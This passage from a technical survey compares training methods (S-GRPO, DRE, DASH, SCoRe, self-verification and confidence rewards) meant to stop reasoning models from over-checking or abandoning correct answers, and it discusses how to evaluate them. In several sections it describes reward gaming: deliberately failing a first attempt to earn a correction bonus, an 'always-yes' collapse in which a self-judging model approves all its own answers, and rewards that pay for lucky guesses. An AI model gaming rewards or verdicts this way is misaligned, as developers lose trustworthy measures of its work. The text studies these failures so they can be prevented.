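For example, suppose a trace is cut at three points, where the forced answers are wrong, right and right, and the full trace ends wrong. The rewards are 0, 1, 0.5 and 0, so the advantages are −0.375, +0.625, +0.125 and −0.375. Each shorter version is an opening of the full trace, so most of the text appears in several versions. Ignoring the division by length, the credit for each stretch of text is the sum of the advantages of the versions that contain it.

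| Stretch of the trace | Versions that contain it | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the first cut | 4 | 0 |
| From the first cut to the second, where the model finds the answer | 3 | +0.375 |
| From the second to the third, where it confirms the answer | 2 | −0.25 |
| After the third, where it loses the answer | 1 | −0.375 |

So this reward credits the derivation and penalizes both confirming the answer unnecessarily and abandoning the correct answer, without a separate model to locate the answer. The table below shows the reported averages over four mathematics benchmarks and GPQA.

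| Model | Accuracy (%): before | GRPO | S-GRPO | Tokens: before | GRPO | S-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen, 7B | 70.0 | 76.0 | 76.1 | 9,147 | 9,248 | 3,556 |
| R1-distilled Qwen, 14B | 80.4 | 79.2 | 81.1 | 5,727 | 6,809 | 3,253 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 8,293 | 8,150 | 4,922 |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.4 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 7,251 | 7,521 | 4,322 |

The 6-point gain for the 7-billion-parameter model is weak evidence that early exits help, since ordinary GRPO gained just as much. The starting score also looks low. Dai and colleagues measured 85.8 percent on MATH-500 for this model before training, while Jiang and colleagues measured 93.3 percent and Deng and colleagues measured 92.0 percent.

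Wei and colleagues later failed to reproduce the shortening. When they trained three Qwen3 models with S-GRPO, the models' traces became 4 to 9 percent longer, average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 1.9 points, and some runs collapsed. The three included Qwen3-8B, whose traces had shrunk by 41 percent in the original experiments. The two teams used different training problems and settings, so developers should probably test the method in a short run before relying on it.

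### Dynamic Rollout Editing

Wei and colleagues designed Dynamic Rollout Editing (DRE) after seeing redundant checking increase in the GRPO run described earlier. DRE creates a shorter version of a sampled trace during training and teaches the model to prefer it.

The program first looks for a safe place to cut the trace. It reads sentence by sentence until it can extract a correct answer. This point may be in the middle of a calculation or at a provisional guess, so the program tests it before cutting. It adds "Final Answer" after that sentence and lets the model finish. If the model gives the correct answer and closes its reasoning, the program accepts the cut. Otherwise it tries the next sentence.

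To build the edited trace, the program keeps everything up to the cut, adds the short ending the model has just written, and has the model write a new final reply. If that reply gives the right answer, the program adds the edited trace to the group. If the reply is wrong, or if the program found no safe cut, it adds an unedited copy instead. Each group contains four sampled traces and, for each one, either its edited version or its copy.

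An edited trace with a right answer scores 1, an unedited trace with a right answer scores 0, and any trace with a wrong answer scores −1. GRPO then turns the scores into advantages as usual. The next table applies this to the earlier group of four traces for the multiples-of-4 problem, assuming that trace A keeps an unedited copy because it has nothing to remove.

| Trace | Original: score | Advantage | Counterpart: score | Advantage |
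|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: reaches 10 and stops | 0 | +0.16 | 0 | +0.16 |
| B: reaches 10, rechecks three times | 0 | +0.16 | 1 | +1.44 |
| C: never reaches 10 | −1 | −1.12 | −1 | −1.12 |
| D: reaches 10, ends on 9 | −1 | −1.12 | 1 | +1.44 |

In trace D, the model abandons a correct answer, and the edited version shows how the trace should have ended. The useless rechecks in B still get a slightly positive advantage, because the wrong traces bring the average score below 0. On an easy problem where all four traces are right and the program edits all of them, the originals get −1 and the edited versions get +1, so training clearly discourages the extra text.

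Each edited trace shares its opening with its original, which usually scores lower. To keep the original's negative advantage from making the shared derivation less likely, the method *masks* the opening, leaving those tokens out of the original's update. The edited trace's update still includes them. In trace D, the derivation of 10 gets only the +1.44. Deng and colleagues' method has no mask, so the two advantages can cancel on the shared opening.

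The last part is a change to GRPO's limit on update size. The edited ending is text the model was unlikely to write at that point, so its probability can rise quickly during an update. Ordinary clipping ignores a token with a positive advantage once its probability ratio passes the upper limit $u$. The modified version, called GClip, keeps the same value for the loss but multiplies the token's gradient by

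$$\frac{u}{r}$$

where $r$ is the ratio. With $u$ at 1.1, a token whose probability has doubled still contributes 55 percent of its unclipped gradient. This lets the model learn the new ending faster, but it also weakens a protection against overly large updates.

The researchers trained only on mathematics problems and tested on mathematics, science (GPQA) and code (LiveCodeBench). "Tokens kept" is the length of the reasoning as a percentage of the untrained model's, and "change" is the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

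| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B-Thinking: tokens kept | Change | Qwen3-8B: tokens kept | Change | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking: tokens kept | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 69% | 0.0 | 73% | +0.4 | 68% | +0.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 69% | +0.8 | 78% | −2.1 | 72% | −2.1 |
| AIME 2026 | 69% | +1.7 | 72% | +0.2 | 72% | −2.5 |
| GPQA | 70% | +0.2 | 77% | +1.6 | 77% | −0.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 83% | −0.5 | 92% | +1.0 | 90% | +0.2 |
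| Average | 72% | +0.4 | 78% | +0.2 | 75% | −1.0 |

Savings were similar on mathematics and science but much smaller on code. On AIME 2024 problems, most of the removed text came after the first correct answer. Average accuracy was 0.7 to 1.1 points higher than with ordinary GRPO, which had lowered every model's score. Wei and colleagues also tried DEER and RCPD, two stopping rules that need no training. Both lowered average accuracy on all three models.

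The comparison with GRPO isn't entirely fair because the researchers chose DRE's checkpoint differently. For DRE, they used the first checkpoint whose average trace was shorter than the point where the untrained model typically reached its answer. For the other methods, they used the checkpoint after 100 steps, or the last one before a collapse. If accuracy tends to fall during training, picking an earlier checkpoint could explain part of DRE's advantage.

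Removing each safeguard in turn caused a different problem. Without the check for a safe cut, accuracy fell and the final replies grew longer, probably because the model had to finish its reasoning in them. Without the mask, the model wrote much less before reaching the answer, and its accuracy later fell. With ordinary clipping, traces shortened more slowly. These results come from selected AIME 2024 problems, but they fit the reasons for adding each safeguard.

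The program accepted edits for 87.2 percent of sampled traces. Some of these traces must have abandoned a right answer, but Wei and colleagues don't separate them from traces that only continued too long. So we can't tell how much the model learned from the cases of abandonment.

### DASH

*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduced DASH, which was designed specifically for abandoned answers. DASH changes the advantages inside the original trace instead of writing a new version, and it needs no other model. It finds the answers the model states by matching text patterns, such as "the answer is" or a boxed value, then divides the trace into segments that each end at a stated answer.

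If $A$ is the advantage GRPO would give the whole trace, each token in a segment after the first stated answer gets

$$a_t = \begin{cases} +|A|\,d & \text{if the segment ends in a right answer} \\ -|A|\,w(t) & \text{if it ends in a wrong answer} \end{cases}$$

The sign therefore depends on where the segment leads, even if the trace as a whole failed. The factor $d$ reduces the credit for repeated confirmation:

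$$d = \max(\gamma^k, \gamma_{\min})$$

Here $k$ is the number of consecutive segments immediately before this one that end in a right answer, and $\gamma$ is below 1. A wrong answer resets $k$ to 0. The factor $w(t)$ rises from 1 at the start of a segment to a maximum of 3, so the penalty grows the longer the model reasons towards a wrong answer.

Separate rules set the advantage for the text before the first stated answer. This text gets the usual advantage if the trace's final answer is correct, a small positive advantage if the trace gave a correct answer but ended with a wrong one, and no advantage if the trace never gave a correct answer.

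DASH also gives partial credit to an abandoned trace before computing any advantages. If a wrong trace normally gets 0, its reward becomes

$$r = \delta\left(1 - \frac{L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

where $L_{\text{after}}$ is the amount of text after the model left the right answer and $\delta$ is the largest possible credit.

Suppose a 4,000-token trace for the multiples-of-4 problem gives 9 after 1,000 tokens, corrects this to 10 at 1,500, confirms 10 at 2,000, and ends on 9. Two other traces in its group are right and one is wrong throughout. Ordinary GRPO gives the trace an advantage of −1. Lee and colleagues don't give their values for $\delta$ or $\gamma$, so this example uses $\delta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. Half the trace comes after the last right answer, so their method gives it a reward of 0.1 and an advantage of −0.89.

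| Segment | GRPO | DASH |
|---|---|---|
| Start to 9 (wrong) | −1 | +0.09 |
| 9 to 10 (right) | −1 | +0.89 |
| 10 to 10 (right) | −1 | +0.45 |
| 10 to 9 (wrong) | −1 | −0.89, growing to −2.68 |

GRPO discourages the successful correction as strongly as the final mistake, while DASH encourages the correction and discourages the mistake. But DASH also gives the opening a little credit, even though it led to a wrong answer. In a trace that only goes from 10 to 9, the derivation of 10 is the opening, so it gets only this weak credit. A trace that states one wrong answer at the end is all opening and has no effect on training.

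Partial credit also lets the model learn from groups in which every trace ends wrong. If one of four such traces reached the right answer before ending wrong, it gets a higher reward than the others, and its $|A|$ is 1.73 however small the credit is.

Lee and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a version that doesn't divide by trace length or standard deviation. They also tested a brevity bonus, which raises the reward of a correct trace by up to 0.2. The shortest correct trace in the group gets the full bonus. The table shows accuracy in percent.

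| Training | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9 | 55.1 | 60.5 | 46.1 | 55.65 |
| GRPO | 67.3 | 53.3 | 61.8 | 45.4 | 56.95 |
| GRPO and brevity bonus | 66.5 | 56.6 | 58.5 | 45.9 | 56.88 |
| GRPO and DASH | 68.0 | 52.6 | 62.1 | 47.2 | 57.48 |
| Dr. GRPO | 66.7 | 53.3 | 62.2 | 50.3 | 58.13 |
| Dr. GRPO and DASH | 67.6 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 47.5 | 59.45 |

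DASH has the best average, 59.45 percent against 58.13 for Dr. GRPO alone. In the paper's conclusion, DASH is also described as the most accurate method on AIME 2025, but in the results table Dr. GRPO scored 50.3 percent there without DASH and 47.5 with it. The improvement over the untrained model on that benchmark is given as 4.7 points in the text but is at most 1.4 in the table. These discrepancies matter because DASH should help most on AIME 2025, where Lee and colleagues say the model most often abandons right answers. Still, the 2.8-point drop there and the 3.1-point gain on AIME 2024 both call for caution, since each benchmark has only 30 problems and each difference amounts to less than one problem.

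The brevity bonus barely changed the average but lowered the AIME 2024 score by 3.3 points compared with GRPO. DASH's traces were no shorter than Dr. GRPO's, so brevity can't explain its gain. Its traces contained 41 percent fewer phrases announcing a change of approach and 13 percent more phrases noting a contradiction. Lee and colleagues interpret the increase in contradiction phrases as better error detection, but on AIME 2025 these phrases increased by a third while accuracy fell.

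They then removed parts of DASH from the GRPO version:

| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO and DASH | 57.5 |
| Without reduced credit for repeated confirmation | 56.8 |
| Without the special rules for the opening | 56.7 |
| Without the growing penalty | 55.3 |
| Without partial credit | 54.6 |
| GRPO alone | 57.0 |

The paper concludes that all the parts contribute, but every reduced version scored below GRPO alone, and the one without partial credit scored below the untrained model. Either the parts work only in combination, or differences of a point or two between runs are partly noise, in which case the full method's 0.5-point advantage over GRPO means little. Results on two other models are better evidence that the method helps. GRPO and DASH together outscored GRPO alone by 1.5 points on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and by 4.1 points on the 14-billion-parameter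 Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

Training with DASH lowered the Nemotron model's accuracy on MATH-500 by 1.7 points. Keeping the model from abandoning correct answers should raise accuracy on easy problems too, so DASH must have either failed to prevent much abandonment there or made the model worse in some other way.

The paper's two sample traces show a slightly different failure from the one DASH penalises. In both, the untrained model states the right answer several times and keeps verifying it until it runs out of tokens. The last answer it states is right, so neither trace meets the paper's definition of an abandoned answer, and the formula has no rule for the text after it.

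### Rewarding lucky guesses

A method that rewards the first correct answer can reward an answer the model had no good reason to give. S-GRPO shows the risk most clearly. Suppose an early exit makes the model guess, and the guess is right with probability $q$. A later exit always gives the right answer, because by then the model has solved the problem. The guess earns $q$ on average. The solution earns 1 if the guess was wrong but only 1/2 if it was right, so it earns

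$$(1-q) + \frac{q}{2} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

The guess earns more if $q$ is above two thirds. The reward would then favour an immediate answer that is right 70 percent of the time over a worked-out answer that is always right.

Dai and colleagues also tested a stricter reward that gives 1 to the earliest right answer and 0 to all others. The solution then earns only $1-q$, so guessing earns more than solving once $q$ exceeds one half. With this reward, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 2.6 points lower on average than with the halving reward, and 7.7 points lower on AIME 2024. The researchers attribute the lower scores to overly strict pressure to keep answers short, and rewarded guesses may also have contributed.

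DRE checks every cut, but the check may not catch a lucky guess. If "maybe it's 10" has just appeared in the trace, the model will probably repeat 10 when it has to finish there. The check shows that the model can give the answer from that point, but it doesn't test whether the reasoning supports it. The program also reads every sentence, which gives it many chances to find an accidental match.

DASH can make the opposite mistake. If a model guesses 10, rejects the guess for lack of evidence and then makes an error elsewhere, DASH penalises it for leaving an answer it had no reason to keep.

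As a simple precaution against lucky guesses, developers can leave out multiple-choice questions and problems with one-digit answers. Hong and colleagues excluded the latter. Developers could also make the model answer several times at a proposed cut, sampling randomly each time, and accept the cut only if every answer is right. A model guessing independently among four options would pass four such tests only 0.4 percent of the time. This takes more computation, and it won't catch faulty reasoning that consistently leads to the right number.

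### Losing useful corrections

These methods use the answer key to decide where a trace should have stopped, but the model won't have the key when it is deployed. As with trimmed examples, a model that can't judge its own answers would also learn to stop after wrong ones.

The scores in DRE give a rough idea of how strong this effect could be. Treat the edited version's score as the reward for stopping. Repairing a wrong answer then raises the score by 2, from −1 to 1. Overturning a right answer lowers it by 2, and rechecking a right answer without changing it lowers it by 1. With the earlier repair rate of 10 percent and overturn rate of 2 percent, a recheck pays off in training only if the probability that the current answer is right is below

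$$\frac{2c}{1 + 2c + f} = \frac{0.20}{1.22} \approx 16\%$$

For accuracy alone, the break-even was 83 percent, so a model that could not judge its answers would learn to skip most of the rechecks that would have helped. The real models lost little accuracy, which suggests they could partly tell when a recheck was worthwhile. An edited trace also keeps any corrections made before the first right answer, so the model still trains on successful ones.

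DASH explicitly rewards correcting a wrong answer. On AIME problems, Lee and colleagues found that models trained with it often recovered from wrong intermediate answers more successfully than models trained with GRPO or Dr. GRPO alone. But if a trace states 8, then 9, then the correct answer, 10, DASH still penalizes the step from 8 to 9. This could discourage the model from trying again on hard problems that take several attempts.

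### Problems without checkable answers

All these methods need a program that can recognise a right answer partway through a trace. This is feasible for mathematics problems with short answers. For code, a developer could run tests on each complete draft, but many traces discuss parts of a program without writing out a full version. Essays, advice and open-ended research have no single right answer for a program to recognise.

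A developer can still train on mathematics and hope that the new stopping habit carries over to other subjects. DECS shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning by 56 percent on GPQA and 34 percent on LiveCodeBench, although its training problems and its answer detector covered only mathematics. DRE's reductions also carried over to science and, to a lesser extent, to code. Neither experiment tested tasks without a definite answer, where the model might stop after its first plausible response and skip a check that the user needed.

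## Training the model to check better

The fixes so far make a model recheck less or stop sooner, but developers can instead try to make its rechecks more reliable. In the best-documented case, training cut the number of correct answers a model changed to wrong ones from 79 to 7 on a 500-problem test, and the model also corrected slightly more wrong answers. But that model revised its solutions only when told to. No published study seems to report comparable figures for a model that rechecks itself within a long reasoning trace.

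### What a more reliable recheck is worth

With the earlier repair rate $c$ of 0.10 and overturn rate $f$ of 0.02, rechecking breaks even at 0.83. Halving the overturn rate moves the break-even to

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.01} \approx 0.91$$

so rechecking becomes worthwhile on easier problems, including those the model gets right 87 percent of the time. Doubling the repair rate would move the break-even by the same amount. The table shows the net change in right answers when a model rechecks 100 answers once.

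| Share right before the recheck | $c$ = 0.10, $f$ = 0.02 | Overturn rate halved | Repair rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | +1.60 | +2.30 | +4.60 |
| 87% | −0.44 | +0.43 | +0.86 |
| 95% | −1.40 | −0.45 | −0.90 |

Doubling the repair rate $c$ helps more on hard problems, but the model still loses as many right answers as before. Halving the overturn rate $f$ halves those losses at every level of difficulty. A developer who wants to reduce abandonment should therefore check how a training method changes $f$, since a higher $c$ alone could raise accuracy.

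### Rewarding a better second attempt

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, measured both rates. They had Google's Gemini models solve a problem, then told them that the solution might contain an error and asked them to correct it if so. Their training method, SCoRe, has two stages:

1. Reward only the second attempt, and penalise the model heavily if its first attempts drift away from those of the original model.
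2. Reward both attempts, and add a bonus to the second attempt's reward.

The bonus is

$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. If $\alpha$ is 2, repairing a wrong answer earns an extra 2 and overturning a right one costs 2.

Both parts are meant to prevent a failure that occurred under ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts. The model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it unchanged, which scores as well on the training problems as learning to correct mistakes.

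The next table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. The paper reports changed answers as shares of all problems, but the table gives them as shares of the first attempts that were right ($f$) or wrong ($c$).

| Training | First attempt right (%) | Second attempt right (%) | Right answers overturned (%) | Wrong answers repaired (%) | Break-even (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
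| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 30.0 | 9.7 | 24 |
| Fine-tuning on successful corrections | 55.4 | 41.2 | 35.4 | 12.1 | 25 |
| The same, plus traces with two right attempts | 53.6 | 54.0 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 58 |
| Fine-tuning on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | 6.9 | 11.3 | 62 |
| The same, plus pairs of two right answers | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 14.5 | 86 |

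SCoRe improved both the repair rate and the overturn rate, but the fall in the overturn rate raised the break-even far more. If only the repair rate had improved, the break-even would have risen from 24 to about 33 percent.

The fine-tuning experiments by Kang and colleagues left open whether training on corrections teaches a model to revise indiscriminately. The second row bears on this question. After training only on successful corrections, the model overturned slightly more of its right answers. Adding examples in which it left a right answer alone lowered the overturn rate to 4.1 percent. However, training on the paired data also lowered the rate, even though that data contained only corrections, so the effect depends on how developers build the examples.

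With $\alpha$ at 2, the bonus brings the total reward to 3 for a wrong attempt followed by a right one, compared with 2 for two right attempts, so a model could gain by getting its first attempt wrong on purpose. There is no sign that this happened on MATH, where first attempts were right 60.0 percent of the time both with and without the bonus.

A model trained on a single attempt scored 61.8 percent on its first attempt but only 59.4 percent after its second. Rewarding right answers was therefore not enough to teach the model when to leave an answer unchanged. Measured against that first attempt, SCoRe's advantage over ordinary training was about 2.6 points, and it required writing a second solution.

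On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, SCoRe lowered the share of correct first answers that Gemini 1.0 Pro changed to wrong ones from 9.1 to 5.7 percent. It raised the share of wrong first answers that the model corrected from 17.1 to 31.9 percent.

A reasoning model probably has less to gain. Part of the original 30 percent overturn rate must come from the instruction, which implies an error even when there is none. The small reasoning model that Zhou and colleagues tested, which carried on unprompted, overturned only 3.6 percent.

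### Rewarding correct judgements of the model's own answers

A more direct approach is to make the model mark its own work and reward it for marking correctly. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, do this in the same reinforcement learning run that teaches the model to solve problems:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each problem, and a program scores them against the answer key.
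2. The researchers put some of these solutions into a new prompt, which asks the model to assess the solution and predict its score.
3. The model gets a reward if its prediction matches the program's score.
4. One update trains the model on the solutions and the judgements together.

They trained Qwen2.5 base models with PPO on 8,523 of the harder MATH problems. The table compares these models' average results on five mathematics benchmarks with those of models trained only to solve problems. The last column shows the approximate score a judge would get by rejecting every solution the jointly trained model wrote.

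| Model | Solving (%): solving only | Solving (%): with judging | Judging (%): solving only | Judging (%): with judging | Rejecting everything (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 24.0 | 24.4 | 26.8 | 74.5 | 75.6 |
| 3B | 32.5 | 33.5 | 35.8 | 74.3 | 66.5 |
| 7B | 41.7 | 42.9 | 46.6 | 69.2 | 57.1 |

The smallest model's large gain in judging is misleading on AIME 2024. It judged 85.0 percent of its answers correctly, but 97 percent of them were wrong, so it would have scored higher by rejecting them all. It did learn something, because on MATH-500 it judged 75.9 percent of its solutions correctly. Accepting them all would have scored only 54.6 percent, the share of problems it solved, and rejecting them all would have scored even less.

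Better judging raised solving accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.2 points. With the judging reward, the 7-billion-parameter model used words like "verify" and "recheck" in 6.5 percent of its solutions, compared with 5.5 percent without it. So most of its solutions contained no explicit recheck for better judging to improve.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 chat models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters only to judge whether solutions were correct. The models generated the solutions themselves but received rewards only for correct verdicts. They then solved problems about as well as models trained to solve them. In order of size, their average accuracy over six benchmarks was 21.7, 29.5 and 38.4 percent, compared with 20.2, 28.5 and 38.9 percent for the models trained to solve problems.

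The 7-billion-parameter judge also wrote solutions about a quarter as long as those of the model given ordinary training (1,152 tokens versus 4,458). The researchers think the judge had learned to recheck only when something was wrong. But it may simply be that ordinary training made the other model's traces longer and the judging reward did not have that effect.

They also planted mistakes in partial solutions to 1,545 problems and let the models continue. The judging-trained model recovered more often than the original or the ordinarily trained one, which is evidence of a higher repair rate. The test doesn't measure how often the models overturn right answers, because every partial solution contained a mistake.

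Alternating periods of solving with periods of judging gave the best average accuracy, at 22.7, 29.4 and 40.3 percent. Mixing both into every update, as Liu, Liang and colleagues do, gave 21.1, 28.5 and 37.2 percent.

Judging in a separate prompt adds a lot of computation, because the model has to write several judgements of each sampled solution. *FABSVer* (2026) avoids this by having the model write its solution and verdict in one pass and rewarding the two together. This is also closer to how a reasoning model rechecks its work when in use.

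### Judging inside the trace

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *S²R*, go further and train the model to act on its verdict. The model solves the problem and judges its solution, then stops if it judges the solution correct and tries again if not. The researchers first fine-tuned models on about 3,000 to 4,600 traces of this kind, leaving the wrong attempts out of the loss so that the models wouldn't learn to write them. They then applied two versions of reinforcement learning. One rewarded only the final answer, while the other gave each solution and each verdict its own score, +1 if it was correct and −1 if it was wrong. The table shows average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks.

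| Model | Before (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | Then final-answer reward (%) | Then separate rewards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6 | 36.7 | 40.3 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 35.3 | 42.4 | 44.1 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.6 | 59.3 | 62.4 | 62.0 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, both versions raised the repair rate and lowered the overturn rate. Scoring the verdicts separately improved overall judging more but gave no consistent advantage in final accuracy.

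Ma and colleagues also compared two ways of judging. In one, the model solves the problem again and compares answers. In the other, it has to check the solution without solving the problem again. With the first method, Qwen2.5-Math-7B approved 91.2 percent of right first answers and rejected 56.7 percent of wrong ones. With the second, it approved 82.8 percent and rejected 68.0 percent. The researchers chose the second because its verdicts were more balanced. It wrongly rejected about twice as many right answers, however, so it isn't the obvious choice for reducing abandonment. A wrongly rejected answer is lost only if the next attempts also fail, which means that

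$$f = \text{share of right answers rejected} \times \text{chance that the trace then ends wrong}$$

and developers can lower either factor.

Later verdicts in the same trace seem to be much worse than the first. With the second method, only 61.6 percent of all verdicts were correct, below both figures for first verdicts.

### Approving every answer

A model can score well at judging its own answers while learning almost nothing about how to judge them. If 95 percent of its answers are right and it approves all of them, 95 percent of its verdicts are correct. A judge that rejects half the wrong answers and 3 percent of the right ones is more useful, but only 94.7 percent of its verdicts are correct.

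Models trained only to solve problems already seem to approve nearly all of their own answers. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, these models scored only 3 to 5 points higher at judging answers than at solving problems, which is what a model would score by approving nearly every answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model got 98 percent of its AIME answers wrong and judged only 5 percent of its answers correctly.

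A model that approves every answer never corrects a wrong one, so its rechecks are redundant. This failure is easy to mistake for a cure because the model also stops overturning right answers. In an extreme case, Kumar and colleagues added pairs of two right answers to the fine-tuning data, and the model stopped changing its answers altogether.

The danger is greatest when the model's own verdict is the reward, because the model can then raise its reward by approving everything. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, call this "always-yes collapse". Their model judged whether its responses met a checklist of instructions, with no answer key. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 73.9 to 55.1 percent in 400 steps. To prevent this, they keep training the judge on labelled and replayed examples, and add a penalty when it approves too many items on failed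 checklists.

When an answer key is available, the simplest way to keep a model from learning to approve everything is to balance the data. Chen, Wang and colleagues put equal numbers of right and wrong solutions in every judging batch, so approving everything scores 50 percent, while the more useful judge in the example scores 73.5 percent. They also take the solutions from the current model, because a model's mistakes change as it trains, and drop problems on which every sampled solution was wrong. When Liu, Liang and colleagues used solutions from a fixed model instead, judging accuracy dropped considerably.

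If the developer uses GRPO, balancing has to start early, because the model learns nothing from a group of responses that all give the same verdict.

*V₁* (2026) trains a model to compare pairs of solutions and score each one. In this setup, the model can avoid judging in another way, by giving every solution a middling score of 0.5. To counter this, the method sets a threshold that stops such scores from earning a reward, and it trains only on pairs that contain at least one correct solution.

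Whatever the guard, developers should report how many right answers the model approves and how many wrong ones it rejects as two separate figures.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A verdict of right or wrong doesn't tell the model how much to trust an answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 after its answer, and use the reward

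$$r = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2$$

where $\text{correct}$ is 1 or 0. A right answer with a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.99, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.81. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.1 loses only 0.01.

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, the model gets the highest average reward, $p^2$, by stating $q = p$. It therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right. The logarithmic penalty that forecasters often use doesn't guarantee this. If an answer is 50 percent likely to be right, stating that confidence gives an average reward of −0.19, so the model would do better to give an answer that is certainly wrong with a confidence of 0, for a reward of 0.

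Qwen2.5-7B was trained with GRPO on 15,000 mathematics problems. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. The ranking score is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, so assigning confidence at random would score 0.5.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
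| Correctness reward only | 72.9 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Correctness and confidence | 72.7 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| The same, after brief fine-tuning | 72.2 | 0.08 | 0.78 |

With the correctness reward alone, the calibration error was about what a model would get by claiming 99 percent confidence in every answer, which is another form of approving everything. The confidence reward largely fixed this without lowering accuracy. The brief fine-tuning on 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1 improved the ranking further, but average accuracy on other subjects was 43.8 percent, compared with 52.5 percent for the model trained on correctness alone.

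For rechecking, the ranking score matters more than the calibration error. A model that assigned 73 percent confidence to every answer would be almost perfectly calibrated on these problems, but its confidence scores would give it no way to choose which answers to recheck. Part of the ranking score may reflect how hard each problem is, as with the probes Zhou and colleagues trained.

A model with reliable confidence could apply the break-even rule itself. With the original rates, it would recheck an answer it considered 70 percent likely to be right and keep one it considered 95 percent likely. Damani and colleagues score only the confidence stated after the final answer. In the invented trace about multiples of 4, the model would lose less by admitting doubt about 9, but the reward would not measure its excessive doubt about 10. Asking for a confidence after every candidate answer, and scoring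 each against the answer key, would penalise both mistakes.

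## How to test whether a training fix worked

To test a fix, a developer can run the model from before and after the training on the same problems, and count the traces in which each version abandons a right answer and those in which it corrects a wrong one. Accuracy and length alone can't show whether the fix worked, because the model may abandon fewer right answers but also correct fewer wrong ones. Detecting a drop by half in a typical abandonment rate takes hundreds of problems, so a 30-problem contest is much too small.

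### Counting four outcomes

One test compares the first candidate answer in each reasoning trace with the final answer. The answer can stay right, change from right to wrong, change from wrong to right, or stay wrong. *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026) counts how often each outcome occurs for a model that reasons about audio. A second language model identified the answer the audio model had settled on just before it began to reconsider.

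| Answer before reconsidering | Ended right | Ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 668 | 56 |
| Wrong | 99 | 309 |

The model changed 7.7 percent of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected 24.3 percent of its wrong answers. It made 99 corrections and 56 new errors, so reconsidering helped this model on balance. By McNemar's test, which compares only the answers that changed between right and wrong, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. Evaluating a fix takes two such tables, one for each checkpoint.

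The net gain in accuracy can hide how many answers a model corrected and how many it spoiled. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese picture puzzles, reports that Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of 101 wrong first answers and changed 6 of 101 right ones to wrong ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash corrected 3 of 99 wrong first answers, excluding one doubtful case, and had a net gain of zero, so it must also have changed three right answers to wrong ones.

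The table also needs separate counts for traces that start wrong, reach the right answer and then abandon it, and for traces with no usable final answer. If the right answer is 10, a trace that states 9, then 10, then 9 again would otherwise count as staying wrong. In *AhaPro*, 84 of 216 labelled traces from the model Doubao lacked a first or final answer, and 40 of those 84 had started out right.

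Publishing the raw counts is best because some papers, such as *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), report corrections as a share of all answers instead of a share of the wrong ones.

### When accuracy hides the change

In this invented example, both models write 1,000 traces for the same problems, and training doesn't change how often the first answer is right.

| Problems | Model | Stayed right | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Stayed wrong | Final accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
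|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Before | 454 | 16 | 9 | 21 | 92.6 | 3,000 |
| Easy | After | 466 | 4 | 7 | 23 | 94.6 | 1,200 |
| Hard | Before | 312 | 18 | 45 | 125 | 71.4 | 5,000 |
| Hard | After | 317 | 13 | 30 | 140 | 69.4 | 2,800 |
| All | Before | 766 | 34 | 54 | 146 | 82.0 | 4,000 |
| All | After | 783 | 17 | 37 | 163 | 82.0 | 2,000 |

The fix halves the number of tokens, and accuracy stays at 82 percent because the model abandons 17 fewer right answers but also makes 17 fewer corrections. The overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that the model got better on easy problems and worse on hard ones. A developer should probably keep this fix if users ask mostly easy questions, but should look for one that preserves the corrections if they bring hard problems.

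*After the Fix* (2026) found this kind of cancellation in agents that reuse notes from earlier tasks. In one comparison, corrected notes turned ten failures into successes and ten successes into failures, so the success rate stayed at 45 percent.

*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) comes close to the recommended format. It reports accuracy, length and the number of correct intermediate answers at each difficulty level of MATH-500. However, this number doesn't show whether the model kept its last correct answer.

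### Measuring both models the same way

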